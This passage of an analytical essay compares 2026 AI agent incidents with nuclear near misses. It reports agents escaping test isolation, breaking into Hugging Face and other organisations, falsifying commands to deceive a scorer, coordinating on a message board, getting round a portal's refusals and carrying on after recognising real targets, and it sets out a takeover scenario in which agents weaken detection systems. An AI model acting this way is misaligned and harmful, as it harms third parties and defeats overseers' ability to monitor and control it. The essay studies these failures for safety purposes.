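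The main weakness of deterrence by sabotage is timing. In nuclear deterrence, a government threatens to respond to an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so a government must judge when ordinary research has become a bid for dominance. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has called this an observability problem. Suppose that in any year there is a 2 per cent chance that a rival is making such a bid, that intelligence agencies would detect it nine times in ten, and that they would raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of years without one. On these invented figures, only about 27 per cent of alarms would be real. A government that acted on every alarm would usually attack ordinary research, perhaps in a country with nuclear weapons.

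The arrangement could also be unstable, as nuclear forces were before both sides had secure submarines. A state that fears sabotage has reason to hide its project, scatter its chips or hurry, which gives its rivals reason to strike earlier. In 2025, analysts at the RAND Corporation doubted that the parallel with mutual assured destruction holds. The proposal might still be better than an unrestrained race, especially if governments agreed in advance on what would count as a bid for dominance and let one another check for one.

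Even a stable arrangement would deter only governments. A threat against data centres may persuade leaders in Washington or Beijing to slow down, but it doesn't align the systems they keep building. People could deter a misaligned AI system only if it had something to lose, expected to be caught, and expected a better outcome from behaving well. The last condition matters because a system that expects to be shut down or retrained either way risks little by resisting.

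MacAskill thinks a misaligned but risk-averse system might prefer a guaranteed share of resources to a gamble on taking over. If the share were worth a tenth as much to the system as total control, and failure were worth nothing, it would gamble only if it thought its chance of success was above 10 per cent. If it were more risk-averse and valued the share at a third of total control, the chance would have to be above one in three. Such a deal might hold for several generations of AI if the systems believed people would keep their side of it. But more capable systems would have a better chance of winning, and at some point the same offer would no longer be enough.

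## Whether AI incidents so far resemble nuclear near misses

Since the summer of 2026, there have been AI incidents to compare with nuclear near misses. In the three best-documented cases, AI agents that a company was training or testing broke into other organisations' computers without anyone at the company intending it. None of the break-ins did much damage, but neither did most nuclear near misses, so how close the break-ins came to catastrophe depends on which barriers were still in place.

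### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which stores AI models and datasets for others to download, announced on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI had broken into some of its computer systems. The company did not know whose AI it was, and five days later OpenAI said the AI was its own.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking an internal test of how well they could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolation to keep the agents apart and off the internet. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those 198 may have been impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks began leaving messages for one another on a shared server and found a way through it to the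 internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and about 700 in the attack on Hugging Face. By the time of the attack, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. They broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

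OpenAI later established that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models. Such tampering could have spread the damage to everyone who downloaded those models.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to prevent this. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led staff to similar activity, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the server. Engineers rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July without understanding what the board had been for. By the next day, agents had built another board.

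The attack on Hugging Face faded partly because many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, though METR does not know why. Hugging Face also detected the intrusion through its own monitoring and shut the agents out, without OpenAI's involvement. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It discovered its own role on 20 July, after agents had also broken into its research systems and set off another alert.

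The barrier that worked best therefore belonged to the victim and was independent of everything that had failed at OpenAI. Safety filters on commercial AI models nevertheless hindered Hugging Face's investigators when they tried to use the models to analyse the attack. The filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the material, so the investigators had to use a model they could run on their own computers.

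### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that six of 141,006 test runs had ended in break-ins at three organisations. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the connection open. The models mostly treated the real companies they found as part of the exercise. In 1979, NORAD's officers had the opposite problem when an exercise looked like a real attack.

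The three models behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Its written reasoning noted early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that the internet was simulated. The package registry's automatic security removed the package.
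- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

In the third case the model's own judgement acted as a barrier, but a late one. Anthropic notes that only its newest model stopped unprompted, which would fit a trend towards better behaviour, but cautions that three uncontrolled incidents cannot establish a trend. The earliest break-in was in April. By the end of July Anthropic had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything.

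### The Medicare statistics portal

In June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and turned to a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent got around the refusals. It obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that it had read patients' records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

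Nothing is known to have stopped this agent, and its task seems to have limited the harm. OpenAI found the break-in by 12 August while reviewing old runs, then waited four weeks before emailing an address meant for security tips from the public. Government documents released in November, summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, show that officials confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the break-in. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email.

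| Incident (2026) | Break-in | Developer recognised it | Victim learned of it | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Within days, from its own monitoring | 16 July |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September | 24 September |

### Whether any of them had a path to catastrophe

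No AI incident of 2026 came as close to a takeover as the Goldsboro bomb came to a nuclear explosion. To take over, the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have needed a goal that outlasted the test, somewhere to keep running after it ended, and a way to stay hidden for months. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account of the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

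Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, was much more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she gives her personal view that the attack was more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full takeover. In her account of how the rest might happen, agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and weaken the systems meant to detect it. They draw in newer models as the company trains them. Staff hand over more and more work until the agents control the company's research, and by then governments and armies may depend on its systems. She thought agents would probably be capable of the first step within another six months.

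"More than halfway" is an impression, and the later steps in her story require many people to overlook a lot for a long time. But some parts of it have already happened on a small scale. Agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters on 19 July. Agents running on a different model found and used access codes and tools that earlier agents had left behind. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained commands that agents had falsified to try to deceive the scorer. The same techniques would have helped agents trying to deceive people.

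These incidents stayed far from a takeover mainly because the agents weren't pursuing anything beyond their tasks. Engineers didn't install that barrier, and nobody can inspect it the way Sandia's reviewers inspected the switch at Goldsboro.

Fewer additional things would have had to go wrong for a large cyberattack. According to the newsletter Telling the Future, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that a more capable swarm might have compromised the banking system. The agents chose Hugging Face because they guessed that it held material about their test. Hugging Face could defend itself, but the choice of such a target seems to have been luck more than the result of a safeguard. If the agents had guessed that a hospital's network held the material, they could have caused deaths without intending harm.

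Agents also strain barriers more than accidents do, because they search for gaps. Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt in a thousand gets past a control. If 700 agents each try once, independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰, or about 50 per cent. If the agents share a message board, one success can be enough for all of them.

Hesitation did not always help either. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because its next step looked unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline.

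### Contained failures or missing barriers

Someone who believes in muddling through can make a good case from these events, because the harm was small and the agents were running without the safeguards that protect public products. OpenAI reports that with ChatGPT's normal set-up, models can be over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure in the same test. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its agents did.

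The companies also disclosed their failures quickly by nuclear standards. OpenAI published a technical report within six weeks of discovering its role, whereas the Sandia review of Goldsboro stayed secret for 44 years. Two days after OpenAI's first announcement, a competitor was searching its own files for the same problem. The nuclear forces that Sagan studied rarely learned from one another in this way.

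However, the companies found most of this behavior late. A false nuclear alarm appears on a screen, and in 1979 officers dismissed one in about six minutes. OpenAI took its first containment measures nearly eight weeks after it first saw forbidden internet access. During that time, the main protection was that the agents were pursuing nothing more harmful than a better score. The comparison with public products is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the route to a takeover that Cotra describes starts inside the company, where the safeguards were off.

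The failed repair of early July resembles NORAD's repair after the 1979 alarm, which left a more general fault in place. OpenAI's agents were communicating again within three days. In June, the people on call knew that agents were using the server as a message board and judged it acceptable. The hope people take from Petrov's story, that a sensible person will step in, depends on that person recognising the danger.

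There is therefore better evidence of learning in how incidents are disclosed than in how they are detected. Detection matters more for the argument from nuclear survival, because people have to notice an error before they can correct it.

### Pauses and repairs

The companies acted within days of finding out. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a summary in an OECD database, also records a temporary halt in training. OpenAI had shut down the family of models behind the attack by 23 July, except for one version that it found six days later. It also delayed its largest training runs.

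The new controls held for about two months. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for the second time in three months, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to escape from its test environments and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. This is closer to the premortem that Chatham House recommends for nuclear forces than anything OpenAI had done before July.

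Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had also dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the report is right, the tests caught the danger before it reached the public, and the company accepted a commercial cost to act on them.

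Reporting has become faster too. Australia waited 83 days to hear about the Medicare breach. By early October, OpenAI was monitoring models in real time during tests, Kwon said, and had told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This is an improvement, although the agent had still gained access.

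### Outside investigators

Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could study the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July, but not the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI or the company's own investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators. Each of the 1,300 transcripts was extremely long, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though they say these agents were often unreliable.

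Nuclear investigators also found altered evidence, at Malmstrom, but at OpenAI the agents under investigation had falsified parts of the record themselves. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report does not include the exact instructions it gave the agents.

METR has since called for independent investigations that trace such behaviour to its cause in training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses from a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards,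 but that the reviewers had not verified this.

### Governments and the new hotline

The United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents on 25 September 2026, about nine weeks after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Governments have rarely moved as fast on nuclear risk. The hotline between Washington and Moscow came ten months after the Cuban missile crisis.

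The two links solve different problems, however. The hotline was for leaders who knew they were in a crisis. In the summer of 2026, there would have been nothing to send over a direct line to Beijing for most of the time, because OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. The usefulness of a channel between governments depends on how well companies monitor their systems and how willing they are to report what they find.

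The channel also resembles the hotline in that it weakens neither side, and measures that would require greater sacrifices have met resistance. Condon reports that after agreeing with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, President Trump said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" while it led China. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which an Associated Press headline called an agreement to "self-police". Auditors with full access could supply much of what METR's investigators lacked, but a company under commercial pressure could withdraw from the accord without breaking any law.

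Australia is considering going further by making it mandatory to report AI security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. The Medicare breach has also strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

### Commentators and the Cuban comparison

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Many people hope that such an incident will prompt diplomacy on AI, as the Cuban missile crisis did on nuclear weapons.

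The historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026), in *History of the Present*, doubts that even a disaster would be enough. In a column first published in The Guardian on 22 August, he put the chance of some AI disaster at over 90 per cent. He wrote that the world came close to the brink in the Cuban crisis even though only a few governments had the bomb and mutual destruction gave them a compelling reason for restraint. He compared AI to ten competing companies each running a Manhattan Project. The first disaster would also hurt some countries and companies more than others, so the rest might carry on. He noted that even after Hiroshima, the Non-Proliferation Treaty took a quarter of a century to come into force.

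Trump and Xi reached their agreement a month later without a disaster, which slightly weakens his argument. But he was writing about joint control of the technology, and they agreed only to exchange information. His strongest point is about uneven harm. Kennedy and Khrushchev compromised because each expected to suffer in the catastrophe, whereas a government that sees a rival's power grid fail may conclude that it should hurry.

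In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, a Bloomberg Opinion column, Andreas Kluth draws on the Cold War more hopefully. He recalls Kennedy's warning to the United Nations that humanity lived under a nuclear "sword of Damocles", and notes that arms control and détente followed. But Kennedy gave that speech in September 1961, and the hotline and the test ban came only after the Cuban missile crisis the following year, which suggests that fear from the crisis did more to bring them about than his warning did. Kluth also acknowledges that the comparison fails in part, because the players in Cold War strategy were people who feared the weapons, while AI systems may become players themselves and do not share the human instinct to avoid catastrophe.

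Cotra worries that there may be no clearer warning. The July agents made little effort to hide from people, and later ones may hide better. In the terms of the near-miss experiments, she treats the attack as a disaster that almost happened, while Anthropic's "cautious optimism" about its own breaches is closer to treating them as disasters that did not happen.

### Missing data and the patterns to watch

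Nobody outside the companies knows how many such incidents there have been. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Telling the Future quotes an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are examining "tens of thousands of incidents" that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Public registers cannot supply the total. The AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page lists the Medicare breach, but an outside register could hardly have recorded it before OpenAI admitted it. NORAD published yearly counts of its alarms until the mid-1980s, whereas AI companies have released figures for particular reviews.

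The number of runs behind the incidents matters as much. Anthropic's six break-ins in 141,006 runs come to about one per 23,500 runs. OpenAI has described a review of billions of runs but has given no comparable rate. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

Even a full count of incidents would be weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. If AI agents had broken into 100 organisations, independently and without disaster, the risk of disaster could still be as high as about 3 per cent per break-in, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That limit would apply to the agents of 2026 and not to more capable ones.

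A rising number of reported incidents would not show which view is right either, because companies that search harder find more. The muddling-through view would gain support if, over the next few years, developers caught escapes within minutes and before agents reached anyone else's systems, if repaired faults did not recur, and if harm stayed small as agents grew more capable. Evidence would favor the luck view if developers kept learning from victims and old records about incidents that monitoring had missed, or if agents got past more barriers each time and stopped only because they had modest goals.

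A few quiet years would be the hardest result to interpret, because agents that had become safe and agents that had learned to hide would leave similar records. Staged escapes could help tell them apart if outside auditors ran them without warning and published how many the monitors caught. OpenAI's exercise in September was a start. The company says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors, but it designed the test and assessed the results itself.
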